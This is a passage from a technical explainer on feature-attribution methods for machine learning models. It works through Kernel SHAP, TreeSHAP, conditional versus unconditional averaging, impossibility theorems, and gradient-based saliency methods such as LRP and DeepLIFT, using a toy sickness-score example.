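where *s* is the number of features switched on and *C*(*M*, *s*) is the number of combinations of that size. If *s* is 0 or *M*, the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to be exact when all the features are off and when all are on.

For the sickness score, this means that φ₀ = 0 and that the scores for fever and cough add up to 2. The other two combinations, with one symptom each, have a weight of 1 / (2 × 1 × 1) = ½. Writing φ for fever's score, so that cough's is 2 − φ, the regression minimises

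½ (5 − φ)² + ½ (5 − (2 − φ))² = ½ (5 − φ)² + ½ (3 + φ)²

The minimum is where 5 − φ = 3 + φ, so φ = 1. Fever and cough each get +1, the same values that averaging over orders gave.

The surrogate approximates the model poorly, predicting 1 for a patient with only a fever, whose true score is 5. LIME also gave +1 with a very wide kernel, because with two features, weighting all four combinations equally gives the same average. With three or more features, the two methods generally give different results.

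Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to combinations with almost no features on or almost all of them on. With ten features, a combination with one or nine features on has a weight of 0.1, while a combination with five on has a weight of about 0.0014. The two extremes have equal weight because a feature is as likely to be added first as last in Shapley's average. LIME, by contrast, gives the least weight to combinations with almost no features on.

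Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of its 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy. While preparing the paper, they discovered that their regression paralleled a formulation of Shapley values that Charnes and colleagues had published in 1988.

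### Faster methods for trees and neural networks

For a tree or a collection of trees, a program can compute Shapley values exactly without trying every subset. Before SHAP, the only method for explaining single predictions of tree models was Saabas's, which follows a case down the tree and credits each question with the resulting change in the average output.

In the sickness tree with fever at the root, the average score is 3 for everyone, 3.5 for patients with fever and 2 for those who also cough. Saabas's method therefore gives fever +0.5 and cough −1.5. With cough at the root, these contributions are swapped, although the two trees make identical predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains that the method violates consistency because it does not average over all orders. Averaging over the two orders here gives each symptom −0.5, which is its Shapley value when absent features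 are averaged out.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes this average efficiently. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. The algorithm sends all subsets down the tree at once and tracks what share of the subsets of each size would take each branch. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, that is on the order of 800,000 steps, however many features the data contain.

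A newer approach replaces the orders of arrival with a probability. It calculates a feature's average effect when every other feature is present with probability *t*, then averages that effect over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 to get the Shapley value. With no symptoms as the reference, fever adds 5 if there is no cough and −3 if there is, so its average effect is 5(1 − *t*) − 3*t* = 5 − 8*t*. Averaged over *t*, this is +1, which is also its value at *t* = ½. For each leaf of a tree, the expression is a polynomial in *t*, so a few well-chosen values of *t* are enough to compute the average exactly. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) applies this method to tree models and other models with a similar product structure, and computes the parts in parallel.

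Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values quickly for neural networks. It splits the network into simple components whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, such as a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs. For each component, it divides an input's Shapley value by the difference between that input and its average to get a multiplier. It then works backwards from the output, combining the multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives.

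This takes much less computation than running the network thousands of times, but combining the components in this way treats the network as linear and the features as independent. In a small test, Lundberg and Lee used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to erase from images of handwritten 8s to turn them into 3s. Across 20 images, methods closer to true Shapley values changed the network's output more.

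### How accurate the estimates are

For models that are neither trees nor suited to Deep SHAP, researchers have improved Kernel SHAP mostly by choosing better subsets. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) pairs each sampled subset with its complement, which contains all the other features. This helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of subsets and their complements. In the sickness score, "fever only" and "cough only" are complements that both score 5, so they cancel out.

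In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) also changed how often each size of subset is drawn. Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large subsets, whereas their Leverage SHAP makes every size equally likely. They proved that the number of subsets needed for a good solution to the regression grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

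They measured the errors on models made of 100 boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP can compute the exact scores. The table shows the average squared error as a percentage of the sum of the squared true scores, with ten subsets evaluated per feature. The version of Kernel SHAP in the widely used SHAP library includes pairing and avoids drawing the same subset twice.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
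|---|---|---|---|
| California (house prices) | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Adult (income) | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.42% |
| NHANES (health) | 5.4% | 0.71% | 0.51% |
| Communities (crime) | 11.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The square root of a 1.4% squared error is about 12%, so an individual score on the crime data could still be noticeably wrong. Pairing alone reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more. All the regression methods did worse when a linear surrogate fitted the model badly, which happens when features interact strongly.

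If the method averages over background data, it runs the model on every background case for each subset. With 50 features, ten subsets per feature and 100 background cases, explaining one prediction takes 50,000 runs of the model.

Several later methods replace the linear surrogate with a more flexible one whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses trees and corrects for their errors. With 40 subsets per feature, its average error was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, though with few subsets it had no clear advantage. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression. OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), models only the differences between each subset and its complement. It matched the tree-based estimator on three tasks with few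 features and clearly beat it on five with more features, once it had enough subsets to detect the interactions.

All these methods fix their sampling plan before computing any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs so far to choose what to evaluate next. Its algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for each untested subset and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then picks the pair of complementary subsets that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values.

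An earlier version of this idea, ShaplEIG, could take hours or days. ShapleyOG reduced the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634 at the same accuracy. On average, it had a lower error than the non-adaptive methods in the same total time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For a model that takes a thousandth of a second per evaluation, a simpler estimator that evaluates more subsets is probably better.

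### From single predictions to the whole model

Developers often compute SHAP scores for many cases and combine them into a picture of the whole model. For the four kinds of patient, with no symptoms as the reference, the scores are:

| Patient | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | +5 | 0 |
| Cough only | 0 | +5 |
| Both symptoms | +1 | +1 |

The simplest summary is a bar chart of each feature's average absolute score. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, fever and cough both get (0 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. Without absolute values, a feature that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half could average zero.

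A summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, keeps the individual scores. Each feature has a row with one dot per case, placed according to its SHAP score and coloured by the feature's value. A dependence plot shows a single feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP score on the vertical axis. It resembles the curve of a generalised additive model, except that cases with the same value can have different scores. Patients with fever have scores of both +5 and +1, and this vertical spread is a sign that fever interacts with another feature.

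The bar chart omits that information, and it can also hide rare but decisive features such as a penicillin allergy. If the allergy changes the prediction by 20 points for one patient in 100 and by nothing for the others, its average is 0.2 points, so it ranks below a feature that changes every prediction by 1 point. Ranking features by their largest score would put the allergy first.

*Summarize with Caution* (2022) argues that averaging is not always appropriate, for reasons like this. In interviews, machine learning developers worked with several rankings of the same features, each based on a different summary statistic. They could use the rankings for different tasks. Seeing more than one also made them less certain that they understood the model, because they noticed more of its complications.

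### The 2017 user studies

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP matches human intuition. They gave the sickness problem to 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked another 52 to divide the $5 from the quiz among the three men. The most common answers matched the Shapley values, which were +1 for each symptom and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. LIME and DeepLIFT matched people's answers much less closely.

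The sickness problem is a weak test of Shapley's rule. Fever and cough play identical roles, so anyone who wants to split the 2 equally will answer +1 and +1, whatever they think about orders of arrival. The quiz is a better test, because someone could reasonably give Adam the whole $5. But the paper gives only the most common answer to each problem, which may not have been given by a majority.

A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper objected that the two problems "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and described a case where human intuition might disagree with it. Part of an image network may output zero for everything except a certain pattern. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered. SHAP can still give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the others, even if the image is random noise. The reviewer later wrote that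 Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns, and recommended the paper for its theory.

The participants also knew exactly how each total came about, so their answers are evidence about how people divide credit when they already understand the rule. This evidence makes SHAP's scores plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but no participant had to use SHAP scores to work out what an unfamiliar model was doing.

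## What SHAP scores depend on and where they mislead

Every SHAP score depends on how the program treats absent features. This choice can change the size of a score and even its sign.

### Three meanings of "absent"

The simplest option is to take missing values from a fixed reference input. If a program is given only that a patient has a fever, it takes "no cough" from a reference patient with no symptoms and outputs a sickness score of 5. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this Baseline Shapley.

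Unconditional averaging, also called "interventional", copies the missing entries from every case in the background data, whether or not that case shares the known features, and averages the outputs. Conditional averaging uses only the background cases that share the known features, such as patients with a fever when fever is the known feature. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores by conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them with unconditional averages, which equal the conditional ones when features are independent.

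If the four kinds of patient are equally common, both kinds of averaging start from 3 and give each symptom −0.5, whereas the fixed reference gives each +1. The values differ because they explain the patient's score of 2 relative to different starting points, the average of 3 and the reference score of 0. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the average may be an outcome that no case could have, as in this example, where no patient has a sickness score of 3.

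The two kinds of averaging differ when symptoms tend to occur together. Suppose again that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither and 10% have each symptom alone. For a patient known to have a fever, unconditional averaging fills in a cough half the time, because half of all patients cough, and gives 3.5. Conditional averaging fills in a cough 80% of the time, because 80% of patients with a fever cough, and gives 2.6.

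| Meaning of "absent" | Output with both symptoms absent | Scores for a patient with both symptoms | Scores for a patient with only a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patient with no symptoms | 0 | fever +1, cough +1 | fever +5, no cough 0 |
| Either average, all four kinds of patient equally common | 3 | fever −0.5, cough −0.5 | fever +1.5, no cough +0.5 |
| Unconditional average, symptoms correlated | 1.8 | fever +0.1, cough +0.1 | fever +2.1, no cough +1.1 |
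| Conditional average, symptoms correlated | 1.8 | fever +0.1, cough +0.1 | fever +2.4, no cough +0.8 |

The model is the same in every row, so a SHAP score means little unless it is reported with the method used to handle absent features and the background data.

### Correlated features

The dispute is easiest to see in the population where every patient has either both symptoms or neither. Three of the additive models described earlier fit these patients perfectly, with scores of 2 and 0. For a patient with both symptoms, the two kinds of averaging give:

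| Curves in the model | Unconditional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fever ±1, cough 0 | fever +1, cough 0 | fever +0.5, cough +0.5 |
| Fever ±0.5, cough ±0.5 | fever +0.5, cough +0.5 | fever +0.5, cough +0.5 |
| Fever ±3, cough ∓2 | fever +3, cough −2 | fever +0.5, cough +0.5 |

Conditional averaging gives the same explanation for all three models, and assigns cough half the credit even in a model that ignores it. Unconditional averaging recovers each model's own curves, but only by running the models on patients with a single symptom, and this population has no such patients.

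Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend unconditional averaging with an example like the first row, in which a model copies one feature and ignores a second that always matches it. They argue that the values entered into a program cause its output, whatever causes what in the patient's body. To measure the effect of entering "fever", one should therefore change that entry and let the others vary as they usually do. Conditional averaging instead selects patients who have a fever, which mixes in the effects of everything else that sets those patients apart. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already right, and attempts to improve it with better conditional averages were a mistake.

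Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of averaging on linear models. They took the correct score to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, and the unconditional scores came much closer to it. But for a linear model this product is the unconditional score, so the result was almost guaranteed, and the case for unconditional averaging depends on the causal argument.

Sundararajan and Najmi found a further problem with conditional averages taken directly from data. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact measurements, any one measurement identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference from the average. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. In data on 442 people with diabetes, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the other seven also got credit in the conditional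 scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating similar measurements as equal reduces this problem, but nobody knows in advance how similar they should be.

"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" recommends Baseline Shapley and proves that it is the only method that meets a list of conditions. One condition is that a feature the model ignores scores zero. Another is that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score. The user can also choose a reference input to suit the purpose. If a rejected loan applicant is compared with a reference person of the same age, age scores zero, and the explanation is left to features the applicant might be able to change. In many cases, though, no single reference input is an obvious choice.

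Averaging can also give different scores to features that play identical roles in the model. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value is further from its average and so contributes more to the unusual total. Their reply seems right for someone who wants to know why the output differs from the average.

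Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of averaging a "catch-22". They object to conditional averaging partly because the scores depend on which features are listed, even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose a clinic where each kind of patient is equally common also records who takes cough syrup, and all the patients who cough take it but nobody else does. Adding this feature to the explanation changes fever's score from −0.5 to −0.83. Cough and cough syrup get −0.08 each, so even their combined score is much closer to zero than cough's original score. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if only one of them listed the duplicate feature.

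They object to unconditional averaging because it runs the model on impossible inputs. If a model of house prices uses the length, width and area of a plot, unconditional averaging combines one plot's length and width with another's area. As with LIME's unrealistic samples, the model's output for such a plot may be arbitrary but still affects the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but gave harmless outputs on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses.

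Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither kind of averaging is right in general. Someone trying to understand a particular model needs unconditional scores, while someone using the model to learn about the world may need conditional ones.

Their first example is a bank that explains its loan decisions. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values. Changing the features that ranked highest on unconditional scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that ranked highest on conditional scores. This test was also bound to favour unconditional scores, because in such a model the unconditional score is exactly the change in log-odds that the test measures. Unconditional scores still make sense as advice,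 because an applicant gains nothing from changing a feature that the bank's model ignores.

In their second example, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than unconditional scores did. However, a researcher can get a similar benefit by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and using unconditional scores.

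Conditional scores may also help reveal hidden proxies. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but it still received credit under conditional scoring because it is correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use the same method to look for the influence of race in a model that leaves it out, though simpler correlation checks would also work.

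Chen and colleagues' distinction settles much of the dispute in principle, but each choice still has a practical drawback. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that conditional scores, unlike unconditional ones, require estimates of how all the features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey cite the opposite concern from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, that unconditional averaging can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. One compromise is to make the changes that unconditional averaging requires but keep only realistic combinations of feature values. Another, in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), uses a decomposition to combine both kinds of score in one explanation.

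### A decisive feature with a score of zero

SHAP scores can mislead even when features are independent. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies together features that each have a mean of zero. SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whether its value is 10 or 0.1.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more troubling example. Their model has two yes/no features, and all four combinations are equally likely:

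| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***x*₁ = 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ***x*₁ = 1** | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1, so the output is 1. Changing *x*₂ has no effect here, while changing *x*₁ raises the output to 1.5. To compute the SHAP scores, one needs four averages:

- Neither feature known: (−0.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75
- Only *x*₁ known: 1
- Only *x*₂ known: (1.5 + 1) / 2 = 1.25
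- Both known: 1

If *x*₁ comes first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so *x*₁ scores 0. If *x*₂ comes first, it adds 0.5, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so *x*₂ scores 0.25. *x*₂ therefore gets all the credit, even though *x*₁ is the only feature that can change this prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues also describe the same reversal in models with continuous features and no sudden jumps in output, so the problem isn't limited to yes/no features. They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

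SHAP scores can be defended as an explanation of why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, which is how Kumar and colleagues read them. On this reading, *x*₂ deserves its credit, because outputs average 1.25 when *x*₂ is 1 and only 0.25 when it is 0. The zero for *x*₁ is also correct arithmetic. But on this reading a score of zero doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant to the prediction. Many readers would assume it does, and data scientists already tend to over-trust SHAP plots.

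### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but give a set of known features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, *x*₁ alone guarantees an output of 1 and *x*₂ alone does not, so *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction. When the output is a number, the user has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

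The corrected scores also don't show whether a prediction requires both symptoms or only one. Fever and cough each get ½ when the prediction is a sickness score of 2, which requires both. They each get ½ again when the prediction is only that the score is above 0, which either symptom guarantees. And since the corrected scores are never negative, they don't show whether a symptom raises or lowers the output.

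In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) raise a similar difficulty with database queries, where researchers also turn "true" and "false" into 1 and 0 before applying Shapley's formula. They find the resulting numbers hard to interpret and add that Shapley's proof of uniqueness doesn't determine which game to use.

The 0/1 game also gives the same value to every set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction, even if one set rules out nearly every way of changing it and another rules out none. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore counts the prediction-changing inputs that each set excludes, considering only those that alter a minimal set of features. Computing the resulting scores takes polynomial time for decision trees.

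Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the original corrected scores, so Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling. It must also check whether each sampled set guarantees the prediction, which is quick for some kinds of model. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs or the training data, so the guarantee covers only those inputs. In tests on 11 datasets, its running time was broadly similar to SHAP's. It took 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP, but about 1.5 seconds on the smallest datasets, where SHAP took a tenth of a second or less.

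The two programs often ranked features differently. On a scale where 1 means the top features match perfectly, their average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, below 0.5 on eight of the 11 datasets, and 0 on the digits dataset. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the two rankings, which overstates the disagreement on the iris data. SHAP scores don't measure which features guarantee a prediction, so the disagreement matters only to someone who wants to know that.

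### An impossibility theorem

A feature can have a positive SHAP score even when increasing it would lower the output, although people often take a positive score to mean that the output would rise. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so an input of *x* = 1, which gives an output of 2, has a score of +2. But 2 is the highest possible output, so increasing *x* would lower it.

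*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this kind of failure is very general. The paper covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, and it requires the attributions to add up. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve and its own background values. SHAP with unconditional averaging has both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which add up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because a feature with a flat curve can still get a nonzero score.

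The theorem also requires that:

- the feature can vary continuously around its current value, or at least take many values there;
- some of the background data lie outside the range of nearby values that the user is asking about;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple bent lines outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly, and decides by looking only at the attributions for one case. The user's sensitivity is the chance of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and the specificity is the chance of answering "falls" when it falls. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. The theorem states that

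sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the case, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

The proof works by changing the model's predictions far from the case being explained. Suppose a model uses only age and gives a 50-year-old a risk of 10 points. Because age is the only feature, its SHAP score is 10 minus the average risk in the background data. In one version of the model, risk rises between the ages of 45 and 55, and in another it falls. We can adjust the risks of people outside that range so that the average is 9 in both versions, which gives age a score of +1 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same can be done for any local behaviour, any score and any number of features.

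A SHAP score of zero doesn't show that the model is insensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is not valid in general.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that trained models are easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature models, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, suitable background data can give the attribution at *x* = 1 the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.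 SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at finding the better direction to move a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it.

LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, probably because they use only inputs near the case being explained. On images, every method performed close to chance. The image test was harsh because it asked about single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions.

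*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result. Scores for individual features can't represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but a score for the whole group can.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. More generally, a user with a specific question can run the model on nearby inputs and look at the results. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any effect larger than ε within a distance δ. With *n* random runs, the chance of finding such an effect is at least

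1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a chance of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000. For the patient with a sickness score of 2, two runs are enough. Removing the fever raises the score to 5, and so does removing the cough, which no row of SHAP scores in the first table reveals.

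## Saliency maps: reading importance from a network's gradients

A saliency map is an image that plots the gradient of a neural network's output with respect to each input pixel. A single backward pass through the network gives all of these gradients. Removing one pixel at a time also shows how a prediction depends on each pixel, but for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels this takes more than 50,000 runs of the model.

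Vision researchers already used the term "saliency map" for a map that predicts which parts of a picture people look at first, and they check such maps against eye-tracking recordings. For a photo of a husky on snow, a gaze map would probably highlight the dog, while a faithful map of the bad wolf classifier from the LIME paper would highlight the snow.

### The gradient as a local explanation

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as an explanation for single cases. If *p*(*x*) is the predicted probability of the positive class, the explanation for a case *x*₀ is

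η(*x*₀) = ∇*p*(*x*) at *x* = *x*₀

The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly.

They tried this on a model that predicts which chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds that contain an epoxide group usually had a positive gradient for that feature, but for steroids it was just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that epoxides don't have their usual effect in steroids. The model had evidently learned this exception, which a global ranking of features would have hidden.

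The method needs a differentiable model, meaning one whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope. A decision tree isn't differentiable because its output changes in steps, and the slope is zero on every step. For such models, Baehrens and colleagues first fitted a smooth approximation and took its gradient, so the explanation depends on a surrogate, as in LIME.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradients to large image classifiers. They started from the linear model, where each pixel's weight shows its importance. A network's score *S* for a class is far from linear, but near a given image *I*₀ it is approximately

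*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

so the gradient *w* takes the place of the weights. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and they plotted the largest absolute value of the three.

They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of the images, while the winner failed on 29.9%. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, without boxes. But finding the object doesn't show that a map is faithful, since the network may rely on the background.

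Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, gradient methods require access to the network's weights.

### Small changes and complete removal

To take a gradient of the sickness score, we have to let each symptom vary between 0 and 1. With *x*₁ for fever and *x*₂ for cough, one smooth formula that gives the right score for all four kinds of patient is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 5*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ − 8*x*₁*x*₂

The gradient for fever is 5 − 8*x*₂, which is −3 for the patient with both symptoms. By symmetry, cough also gets −3.

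A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, weight times value is exactly what a feature contributes to the total. In this example both symptoms have the value 1, so each still gets −3, and the two attributions add up to −6 although the patient's score is 2.

Occlusion removes part of the input altogether. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising an object or its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position:

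importance of a region = *f*(image) − *f*(image with the region covered)

Covering the dog's face with a square in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the network's top prediction. This method, called occlusion, needs no access to the weights, but it requires running the network once for each position of the square.

For the sickness score, covering the fever gives 2 − 5 = −3, the same as the gradient. With cough held fixed, the score changes linearly with fever, so a tiny change and complete removal have the same effect per unit. LIME with a very narrow kernel also approaches −3, because it makes the same comparison as occlusion.

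The agreement depends on the values the formula gives between the four kinds of patient. Replacing 8*x*₁*x*₂ with 8*x*₁²*x*₂ leaves all four scores unchanged, and occlusion still gives −3, but the gradient for fever becomes 5 − 16 = −11. If every patient either has a fever or doesn't, no data can show which formula is right. The problem is less severe for images, because pixels take intermediate values.

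### Saturation

Gradients and occlusion can both miss the features that matter most. Take the clinic that only wants to know whether a patient's sickness score is above 0, and write its rule as

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = the smaller of 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₂

For a patient with both symptoms, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is 2. Slightly lowering either value leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Removing one symptom completely also leaves the output at 1. Each symptom gets a score of zero, although the two together are the whole reason for the "yes".

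Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to argue against both methods. Its output has saturated, meaning that further evidence no longer changes it. An image classifier's output may also saturate when a picture contains several clear signs of a cat. Covering all the signs at once would reveal their importance, but the number of combinations to try grows exponentially.

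### Other ways of going backwards

Several methods keep the single backward pass but change what travels along it. To compare them on the sickness score, we need a network with layers:

score = 5 × ReLU(*x*₁) + 5 × ReLU(*x*₂) − 8 × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and changes negative ones to 0. The network has three hidden units, and the third is active only when both symptoms are present. The network's gradient for the patient is again 5 − 8 = −3 with respect to each symptom.

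**Guided backpropagation.** In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its own input was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block any gradient that is itself negative:

*R*(below) = *R*(above) if the unit's input and *R*(above) are both positive, and 0 otherwise

They got the sharper pictures they wanted of the patterns that activate a unit, but they point out that the result is no longer a true gradient. In the sickness network, the gradient that reaches the third unit is −8, so the rule discards it and each symptom gets +5, which leaves the interaction out of the explanation.

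**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that a gradient describes how the output would change, which has no direct connection with how large the output is. Their method takes the output itself as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. Unit *j* passes its relevance *R*ⱼ to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

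*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is input *i* times its weight, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of these products plus a constant called the unit's bias. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share that goes to the biases. LRP uses no derivatives, so it also works for units whose output jumps from one value to another.

For the patient, the output of 2 divides into 5, 5 and −8. The third unit's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it passes −8 to each symptom and +8 to its bias. Each symptom ends up with 5 − 8 = −3. Shrikumar and colleagues cite proofs that this basic rule always gives the same result as gradient × input, up to a scaling factor.

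The shares become enormous when *z*ⱼ is close to zero. One remedy adds a small number ε to *z*ⱼ, or subtracts it if *z*ⱼ is negative. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (α × *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / *z*ⱼ⁺ + β × *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ / *z*ⱼ⁻) × *R*ⱼ, with α + β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The first two hidden units then get 1 each and the third gets 0, so each symptom scores +1 instead of −3. Both versions satisfy Bach and colleagues' definition of LRP, which is a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so an LRP map is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

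**DeepLIFT.** Shrikumar and colleagues' own method explains the difference between the output and its value for a reference input. If Δ*t* is that difference, the contributions *C* have to satisfy

Σ *C*(Δ*x*ᵢ, Δ*t*) = Δ*t*

Each unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, and the multipliers combine through the layers as in Deep SHAP. With a symptom-free reference patient, the third unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. Each symptom gets 5 − 8 × ½ = +1. The method also solves the clinic's saturation problem. The sum of the symptoms rises by 2 and the output by 1, so each symptom gets ½.

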